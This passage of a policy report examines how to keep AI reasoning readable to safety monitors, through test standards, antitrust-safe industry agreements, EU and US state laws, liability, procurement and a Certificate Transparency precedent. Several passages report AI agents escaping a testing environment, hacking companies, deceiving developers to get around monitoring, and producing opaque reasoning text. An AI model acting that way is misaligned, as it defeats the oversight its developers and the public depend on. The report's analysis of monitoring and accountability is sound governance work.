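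A standard that treated a fall of 0.05 in a monitor's score as a warning would need something like 1,000 test runs of each kind, or companies would spend their time arguing about random variation. The monitor in the earlier example scored about 0.86. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone would put its measured score anywhere between about 0.79 and 0.92 in 19 tests out of 20. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to between 0.83 and 0.88.

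A different problem is that improvements in monitors can mask a decline in readability. Suppose a company's model scores 0.80 with this year's monitor, and its new model scores 0.80 with next year's better monitor. If the old model would have scored 0.86 with the new monitor, readability has fallen even though the score is unchanged. The standard would therefore have to require evaluators to retest an older model whenever the monitor changed.

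OpenAI's 24 test environments would be a reasonable starting point, since they cover several kinds of misbehaviour. But a laboratory might hesitate to be certified on a rival's tests, and OpenAI would have had more practice with them than anyone else. An independent evaluator could take over the tests, discard those that no longer separate good models from bad, and write new ones.

### Measuring a design or forbidding it

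The invented standard only requires developers to measure and report, so OpenAI could have released Astra under it with the same architecture, as long as it published the depth multiple. A standard could instead set a minimum score and leave the design to the developer. Or it could ban a design, for example by allowing a frontier model only one pass through its layers.

A duty to report makes sense while the science is unsettled. If researchers later find that twice the depth is harmless, no laboratory will have given up a good product unnecessarily. But if the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, reporting alone would not remove the temptation to defect.

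A flat ban on loops acts on that temptation directly, but it would still permit a very deep ordinary model. It would also stay in force after researchers had found a better way to monitor models, until the committee changed it. A minimum score avoids both problems, but the developer learns whether it has complied only after paying to train the model. The best first standard is probably one for reporting, written so that a regulator or a group of buyers could add a minimum score later. A reporting standard also has a legal advantage, since every company remains free to choose its own design.

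### When rivals agree not to use a technique

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons for making them.

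Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development could look like such an agreement. An agreement to avoid recurrent depth is a less obvious case, because each laboratory could still release as many models as it liked. But it would keep a cheaper or better product from customers who wanted it, so a court might treat it much like an agreement to limit output.

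The legal risk also depends on how the companies coordinate. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal contract between the companies carries the greatest risk. An intermediate option is for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a contract between the companies, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The same options exist for readable reasoning, with a monitorability score in place of a capability test.

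Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause more likely to work, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Similarly, a promise to keep reasoning readable would be useful to rivals if it specified the forbidden act, the threshold, the checker and the consequence, but those details would also help a plaintiff suing them. Legal advice may therefore be part of the reason AI developers' promises have been vague.

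In September 2026, nine days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. In the United States, a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses. The public statements contained no offers or terms, which should make an agreement harder to prove. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

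### Where courts and regulators have drawn the line

Until 1978, the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers barred members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Laboratories would make much the same argument if they defended a pact by saying that competition makes AI unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market, but company lawyers could not rely on that.

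The Court did accept that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, which is a better argument for a test method. Customers can't see how monitorable a model is, so a developer gets little credit for spending money on monitorability. A common score would let companies compete on it, much as fuel-economy figures let carmakers compete on running costs.

Carmakers provide the clearest example of cooperation that held safety back. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued their trade association and the four big American manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies shared patents on the devices and, the government said, agreed that none of them would install one before the others were ready. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but after the state approved devices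 from independent makers, they fitted controls to their 1966 models. They settled later in 1969 without admitting guilt. The court's decree barred them from restricting one another's decisions about when to install controls and from exchanging certain confidential technical information.

The European Commission's AdBlue decision of July 2021 distinguished cooperation on technical standards from an agreement to limit competition. AdBlue is a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, and a car with a bigger tank can clean more of its exhaust between refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met for years to discuss the technology, and reached an understanding on tank sizes and refill ranges. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total, and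 spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck or on quality standards for the liquid.

A shared test for monitorability resembles the standard filler neck. An agreement that a score of 0.75 on that test was good enough, and that no laboratory would advertise a higher one, would resemble the carmakers' agreement on tank sizes. Laboratories could also repeat the American carmakers' offence by developing a better monitor together and agreeing that none would adopt it until all were ready. A pact to keep reasoning readable would instead preserve a protection that competition threatens to remove, and neither car case shows whether that would be lawful.

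A closer parallel is a European agreement on washing machines. In the late 1990s, manufacturers with nearly the whole European market agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines, which accounted for roughly a tenth of sales. The Commission found that this restricted competition but approved it in 2000, because buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. An agreement on readable reasoning would be harder to justify, because nobody can reliably quantify the accidents it would prevent and customers might never notice a saving. Still, the case shows that European law can allow rivals to agree to give up a product, whereas American law has no such clear route.

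### Protection for standard-setting

Competition law gives some protection to open standard-setting. A US statute of 2004 makes courts judge the work of standards organisations under the rule of reason. If an organisation notifies the government in time, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part. To qualify, the organisation has to be open and balanced, with due process and a right of appeal. The Frontier Model Forum would probably struggle to meet those conditions because its membership is limited. EU guidelines similarly treat a standard as normally safe if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can access it on fair terms.

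Companies have much less guidance on safety cooperation outside standards bodies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. One FTC commissioner warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". The International Center for Law & Economics quotes this warning in asking the agencies to confirm that they will treat open, non-discriminatory safety standards leniently. In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. A company can ask either agency about a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

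Accounts differ on how much this uncertainty holds companies back. Just Security reports that the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (copying a model by training on its output) and had not discussed how to counter it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Both may be right, because cautious lawyers can stop a lawful conversation. But an open standard for measuring and reporting seems well within the protected area, so antitrust law is a poor reason for not having started one.

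### The proposed exemption

A ban on a profitable design would need firmer legal protection. In July 2026 US senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). One of the six kinds of AI risk it lists is that a system could substantially reduce the ability of a developer, evaluator, auditor or government to monitor or control it. The loss of readable reasoning fits that description fairly well, though an opponent could argue that the description refers to systems that evade monitoring, not to designs that developers choose.

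The bill would let companies share information about such a risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce the risk, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They would not have to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their action had another purpose. Even then, a court could stop them if the government showed that the agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

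An agreement to keep reasoning readable could have difficulty passing that test of purpose. In the four-laboratory example, each laboratory wants an agreement partly to avoid losing customers to a rival's cheaper model. A plaintiff could call that a substantial commercial purpose, and the laboratories would have to show otherwise. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so a small developer might not know that its largest competitors had made an agreement. The bill has no expiry date and doesn't require the parties to an agreement to let others join.

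Just Security's article supports the bill and compares it with a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The agencies had said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent such sharing, but their statement could not bind private plaintiffs, so Congress legislated twenty months later. The comparison is strongest for sharing information, because the 2015 law didn't let companies agree to withhold products. The article's writers also have a stake in the bill, as their Law Reform Institute advised its sponsors.

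Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an exemption from competition law, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By then the companies had sought a much broader exemption, for a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together, but their encouragement gives the companies no protection under federal law.

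In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of competition experts whether rivals who agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One suggested that a standards organisation could address the safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition.

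### Who writes the rules

The warning is well founded. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a US fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many local governments adopted as law. The steel makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Although the steel makers had followed the association's rules, the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that they could be liable to a maker of plastic conduit.

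AI companies could do something similar with less effort by choosing tests that suit their own models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics also suspect OpenAI's September call for US-led international standards was partly an attempt to entrench the leading companies. These suspicions are a reason to look at who would bear the cost of a standard, though they don't show that any particular standard is bad.

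If a standard required 2,000 runs in each of 24 environments, at $2 per run, the 48,000 runs would cost $96,000 per model. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but a university group or a start-up might decide not to release its model. Limiting the standard to models near the frontier would spare most of these smaller developers the cost. It would also exempt small looped models such as ByteDance's Ouro, which researchers need to study how loops affect monitorability.

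Standards need to treat open-weight developers differently, because requiring a working monitor on every copy of a model would exclude them. Testing the model's reasoning text would not exclude them, and might favour them, since outsiders can run the tests without asking permission. But users could retrain the model until its text was useless to a monitor, so a certificate for an open-weight model should apply only to the version that the evaluator tested.

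Excluding the large laboratories would not work either. They know how their models are built, they run the biggest monitoring systems, and their staff invented many of the existing tests. Without their help, outsiders could easily define depth in a way that the next architecture made meaningless. A sensible division would let the laboratories' engineers help write the definitions and test methods, while evaluators, customers, smaller developers and independent scientists held most of the votes and chose any pass mark. Such a committee would be slower than the Forum, but its standard would be easier to defend in court and harder for rivals to dismiss.

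## Legal duties and agreements between states

A laboratory can usually ignore an inconvenient standard unless a buyer or legislature requires it. A law can deter laboratories from dropping readable reasoning, reveal sooner when one has done so, or bind all competitors at once so that none loses customers by complying. So far, lawmakers in Europe and three American states have mostly required disclosure.

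### How law changes the calculation

In the four-laboratory example, a laboratory that saved 10 units on computing by dropping readable reasoning would end up 3 units better off. A fine of 6 units with a 50% chance of detection would, on average, cancel that gain.

Disclosure helps sustain an agreement among the laboratories. If rivals learn of a breach sooner, the agreement can hold even when a laboratory would save more by breaking it. With δ at 0.8 and periods of three months, the agreement would hold for savings of up to 10.7 units with annual disclosure and up to 14.2 units with quarterly disclosure. But this works only if rivals see what a developer discloses, or if a regulator acts on it for them.

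A mandate works even if the laboratories don't trust one another. In the original example, where a defector takes 10 units of business from its rivals, a ban that all four laboratories obey leaves each at zero instead of −16.

### The EU's model reports

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act some other way.

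A signatory has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model's architecture in general terms and explains how it differs from the company's other models. It also covers anything that materially changes the risks or the ways of managing them. The chapter's examples include a new architecture that makes models much more efficient or capable, and information about whether safeguards still work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send the information on material changes without delay.

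A change like Astra's would therefore have to appear in the report. The chapter gives legibility only as an example, and signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. This weakens the objection a company could make that Astra's sentences were mostly legible and that the problem was what the model left out. OpenAI released Astra a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these powers allow the Commission to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

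The report must also outline the techniques the company plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ. A developer that intends to add loops soon should therefore mention them before the looped model exists. The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. These rules could give the AI Office much earlier warning than the two days the public had before Astra's release.

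Rivals would not get the same warning, because the AI Office must keep commercial secrets and the public sees at most a summary with sensitive details removed. Outside evaluators could partly make up for this. Signatories must give some of them free access to the most capable version of a model and to its chain of thought, and generally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. But the duty covers chains of thought only "if available", so a company whose model writes none does not have to provide any.

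Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the earlier example of two coding companies, keeping a model monitorable cost $200 million a year. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest possible fine would be $1.2 billion, or six years of that cost. This gives companies a strong reason not to hide a loss of monitorability, but a weaker reason to prevent one, because the chapter sets no minimum for monitorability. A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, using criteria that it writes and justifies itself. The AI Office could reject that justification, but there is no public sign that it has done so because a model was hard to monitor.

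### California, New York and Illinois

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

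SB 53 never mentions chains of thought or monitorability. If a developer's risk assessment relies on reading a model's reasoning, an honest summary of the assessment should mention that the reasoning has become harder to read. But a developer that relies on other safeguards could release a model like Astra without reporting the change.

A developer could make its own promise enforceable in California by putting it in the framework. If it wrote there that no model would exceed a certain depth, and then secretly built one that did, the state's attorney general could sue it for breaking its own rule. The companies' existing statements carry no such consequence. The developer could still change the rule, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is roughly what a company needs if it wants to promise restraint only for as long as its rivals show it, since it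 could openly withdraw the promise if they stopped. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, an amount the coding company that saves $200 million a year would recover in less than two days.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But a developer that can't read its model's reasoning is less likely to discover the deception, so the company with the worst monitoring might have the fewest incidents to report. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also don't specify what investigation must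 follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could presumably delete the raw reasoning that would explain an incident. The EU's chapter is stricter here, since it requires companies to analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident, and to keep the relevant information for at least five years.

SB 53's whistleblower protection could help expose a breach. A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger or a violation of the law. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

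The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that lawmakers dropped an earlier plan for outside audits. However, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting requirements. Going through this office is probably the easiest way to get a duty to report monitorability into American law, because the office could add one without a new statute.

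Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and has the same 72-hour deadline. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law's main addition, an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had followed a rule about readable reasoning in its framework, but could not fault the company for having no such rule. The company also hires the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

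| Law | Who must comply | Main disclosures | Largest penalty | Would a developer have to report a change like Astra's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Full report to the AI Office and sometimes a public summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, to the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million | Framework, risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Only if it affected the risk assessment |
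| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers, if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Similar, with incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably the same as California, unless the regulator adds a duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly frontier developers earning over $500 million | Similar, with incidents within 72 hours and annual audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably the same as California, though an auditor could check it against the company's own rule |

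### Matching the remedy to the tax

Delaney and colleagues consider stronger measures than these laws contain, and recommend some steps however large the monitorability tax is. They say developers should publish monitorability results in their system cards, and governments should start building the means to verify compliance before they decide whether to regulate. They also recommend that outside researchers look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case the effort to preserve today's architectures fails.

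They think companies could coordinate voluntarily if the tax is small. But the tax can cut a company's profit by a larger percentage than it raises its computing costs. Few managers would call the tax small if, like the coding company, they spent 20% more on computing and lost 40% of their profit.

If keeping AI reasoning readable is too expensive for companies to do voluntarily, a government could require every sufficiently advanced model in its jurisdiction to have a monitorable chain of thought. Companies could then pass the extra cost on to their customers, because no domestic competitor could undercut them. A national rule becomes harder to sustain as the expense grows, since foreign companies might take the customers or developers might move their research abroad. An international agreement might then be necessary.

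*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by one of the report's authors, describes an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers who guessed how much more efficient models with latent reasoning would be by the time AI reached general human ability. Their median guess was ten times, but the guesses varied hugely. The paper's author guesses that coordination would probably fail if the penalty for readable reasoning was more than about threefold. With a threefold penalty, the monitorable coding company would spend $3.00 on a task that its rival sells for $1.50. With a tenfold penalty, it would spend $10.00.

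These are only guesses, but they suggest that governments should act before the tax grows, because a rule against a design that cuts costs by 20% would face much less opposition than a rule against one that cuts them by two-thirds. Delaney and colleagues' three kinds of remedy can also work together. For example, a national law could require disclosure immediately and include a mandate that takes effect only when other countries adopt the same one.

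### Accountability in court

In November 2026, Winter and Cullen O'Keefe argued that AI nobody can monitor undermines legal accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinise. They begin with that year's incidents. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems, and Google's Gemini had broken out of an outside company's testing environment and hacked several companies. Both men had already worked on a related proposal, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and argues that developers should design agents to obey the law.

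The invented server case shows why readable reasoning could matter to a court. A human administrator who shortens the retention period for access logs has done nothing wrong if the aim was to save disk space, but may have committed a crime if it was to destroy evidence before an audit. A court has to work out the reason from emails, testimony and circumstances. If an AI agent took the same action, its chain of thought might be the only record of the reason. Without it, investigators might be unable to tell a routine cleanup from a cover-up, or whether the agent's instructions, its training or its user was to blame.

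A chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, so a court that treated it as a confession could reach the wrong answer. But courts already deal with unreliable documents, and they could compare the text with server records. The legal argument for keeping reasoning readable is weaker where the law doesn't depend on anyone's reasons. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital may be able to recover its losses from the developer without showing what the agent was trying to do.

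### Liability

In an American negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the developer was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. A developer might reply that nobody could have predicted the obscure steps by which its agent caused the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on how negligence law should treat autonomous agents, argues that this defense misplaces responsibility. If courts agreed, a developer could not escape liability by building a system too opaque for anyone to predict.

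Liability could give laboratories a much stronger incentive to keep reasoning readable. In the example, each defection does 20 units of harm to people outside the industry. If courts made the defector pay for half of that harm, dropping readable reasoning would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 17 units, instead of 7.

Victims may be unable to prove what happened, especially if the developer hides the model's chain of thought or never had one. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. This makes opacity a risk for the developer as well as the victim. But the directive mainly covers injuries to people and damage to private property,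 so a company that lost money when an agent broke into its servers would have to rely on other law.

Liability can also discourage testing. A company that measures a fall in monitorability and releases the model anyway has created evidence that it knew about the danger, so its lawyers might prefer that nobody ran the test. A legal duty to test would remove the option of not testing. Lawsuits are also a poor defence against the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth.

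### Public procurement

Governments can also set conditions as customers. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* suggests that they could refuse to buy any AI whose monitorability falls below a set level. An agency can often change its purchasing terms without new legislation, and it can inspect raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement.

A government contract that required readable reasoning only in the product being sold to the government would not achieve much, because the laboratory could use an unreadable model for everyone else, including its own researchers. The contract would have to cover all of the laboratory's frontier models, and some laboratories would rather lose the contract than accept that. A defence ministry that feared falling behind an adversary might also prefer the most capable model available, even if its reasoning were unreadable.

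Federal contracts could weaken state law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a contract requiring secrecy could override a duty to publish.

### Objections to a mandate

A law that required written reasoning might outlast its usefulness, as might a standard that banned loops. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting a minimum monitorability score instead. The European Commission's code already recognises that a company may reach equal or better safety by other means. A mandate could also expire after two or three years unless lawmakers renewed it. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must review annually whether the state's definitions of frontier models and developers are still suitable. It would be sensible to review a monitorability rule as often.

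A mandate might also help foreign competitors. The EU reduces this problem by applying its rules to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it built the model. An American law could do the same, which would stop foreign companies from using unreadable designs to undercut American companies in the United States. But they could still win customers in other countries, and a rule about sales would not cover a model that a foreign laboratory used only for its own research.

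Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because anyone can copy them from a country without the rule. A government could still forbid large companies from offering an unmonitorable model as a commercial service. Most businesses would rather buy AI from a cloud provider than run a huge model themselves, so the ban would cover much of the market. Like any rule on American laboratories, it would not stop criminals or hostile governments.

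The most difficult objection is that the law might protect text that is no longer informative. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* concedes that the policy report may have been too optimistic about this. As the report neared completion, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research showed that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote phrases such as "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", although nobody had replaced its written reasoning with latent reasoning. A rule that merely required a chain of thought would have allowed this. The law could rule it out by requiring that monitors catch misbehaviour, but if every frontier model started to fail that requirement, the government would have to either stop their release or lower the standard. Developers have some control over whether reasoning stays readable. DeepSeek put significant effort into making R1's reasoning readable, and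 the post suggests that a developer might paraphrase a model's reasoning back to it during training, so that private phrases never become useful.

The same post warns that a successful ban on latent reasoning could lead to a sudden and dangerous jump in capability later. If governments kept the ban for several years while computing power grew, every laboratory could apply that power to the newly permitted designs at once when the ban ended or collapsed. The author is undecided whether the extra years of readable reasoning would be worth this risk. A government could reduce the risk by relaxing the rule gradually, for example by letting the maximum depth double each year, and by allowing small experiments with the banned designs. The experiments would show regulators what to expect, but they would also make it easier for a laboratory to scale up in secret.

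### What governments are discussing

If national rules push customers or research abroad, the United States and China would be the most important parties to an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released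 after the talks mentioned it.

Neither government has publicly linked these talks to readable reasoning. The incident channel is the most practical connection, because each side could learn much more from the other's accidents if the AI agents involved had left a readable record of their reasoning. "Human control" could also come to include a duty to keep AI monitorable, but for now either government could claim to respect human control while its companies built models that reason almost entirely in their internal numbers.

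Britain's plan is broader and a little more specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Monitorability scores would fit under disclosure, and depth reports under independent checks. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and every member has to accept the wording, so a compact is more likely to establish a common reporting practice than to ban an architecture.

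A binding agreement would need inspection, and of the two leading countries, the United States could inspect more easily than China. Several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which American officials could download and measure for depth without permission. The leading American models are closed, so China would have to rely on reports from the companies or from an inspector it trusted. Either country could also hide internal models. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls an agreement difficult but not impossible, provided that both governments come to see monitoring as essential to safety and in their mutual interest. Each has a selfish reason to do so, because a government that can't tell what its own AI agents are planning has a problem whatever its rival does.

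## Precedents from internet standards

Rivals have sometimes protected a shared safeguard without a treaty or a new law. Web companies have tried this several times, because no single company controls the web and a careless one can harm the others' users. Their attempts to police website certificates, limit online tracking and strengthen encryption had very different results.

### Certificate Transparency

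When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to an encryption key. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the document after checking that the applicant controls the site. Any authority that browsers trust can usually issue a certificate for any site. Confidence that certificates are genuine is therefore a shared good, and close to a weakest-link one, because an attacker needs to fool or break into only one authority. An authority that skimps on security saves money, while most of the risk falls on websites and users who never chose that authority.

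In the summer of 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report by the security firm Fox-IT, reports 531 fraudulent certificates. One, created on 10 July, let somebody impersonate Google. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, checked that certificate's status, so somebody was probably intercepting their users' traffic.

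DigiNotar noticed some of the fraudulent certificates on 19 July and revoked them, but it did not immediately tell its customers or the authorities, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*. It missed the Google certificate, which did not appear in its records. The public learned of the breach in late August, after a user in Iran posted about a warning from Google Chrome. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt. The penalty for a breach was therefore already severe, but a breach could go unseen for seven weeks.

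Google engineers designed a way to shorten that delay. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013; RFC 6962) describes public logs that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the design as an experimental protocol. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a near-final version to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. The authority puts the timestamp in the certificate, and a browser can refuse any certificate without one. Website owners, or monitoring services working for them, check the new entries for certificates the owners never requested.

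Log operators also have to prove that they keep their promises. They do this with hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if a file changes at all. Suppose a log holds four certificates with hashes a, b, c and d. The operator hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h, then hashes g and h together to get the root, k, and signs it. To prove that the log contains the third certificate, the operator needs to supply only d and g. Anyone with the certificate can compute c, hash it with d to get h, then hash g with h and check that the result is k. In a log of a billion certificates, the proof needs about 30 hashes.

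If the log later adds four more certificates, whose combined hash is l, its new root is the hash of k and l. The log can then supply l to prove that the first four entries haven't changed. If a log showed different versions to different people, it would have to sign two conflicting roots, and anyone who compared them would have proof of its misbehaviour.

Few authorities used the logs at first. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications* (2018) found that the early entries came mainly from Google and GoDaddy, and that authorities had privacy, business and security reasons not to publish. Google used Chrome to change their incentives in stages. From early 2015, Chrome stopped displaying a company's name beside the web address if its premium certificate was not in a log. That autumn Symantec, one of the biggest authorities, admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the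 site owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

The general rule came in 2018, when O'Brien (2018), in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, told certificate authorities that Chrome would show a full-page warning for any site with an unlogged certificate issued after 30 April. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, found that over 60% of encrypted web traffic already supported the system and that it rarely caused errors. They attributed this to gradual enforcement and to the small number of authorities, who could do the work for millions of websites.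 They also doubted that the system would have succeeded if only smaller companies had supported it. Chrome had more than two billion installations, so authorities could not ignore it. Firefox did not enforce logging until February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

The logs also allow a penalty that falls mainly on the defector. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from the authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock after repeated compliance failures. Certificates with a log timestamp from before the deadline would keep working, so existing customers had time to switch.

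But someone still has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. All twelve were in the public logs, and Cloudflare sells a service that monitors those logs, but the company noticed none of the certificates until outsiders reported them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) attributes the failure to alerts that did not cover numerical addresses and to more entries than staff could review. A public register of AI models' depth or monitorability could fail in the same way if no evaluator had the time and money to read it.

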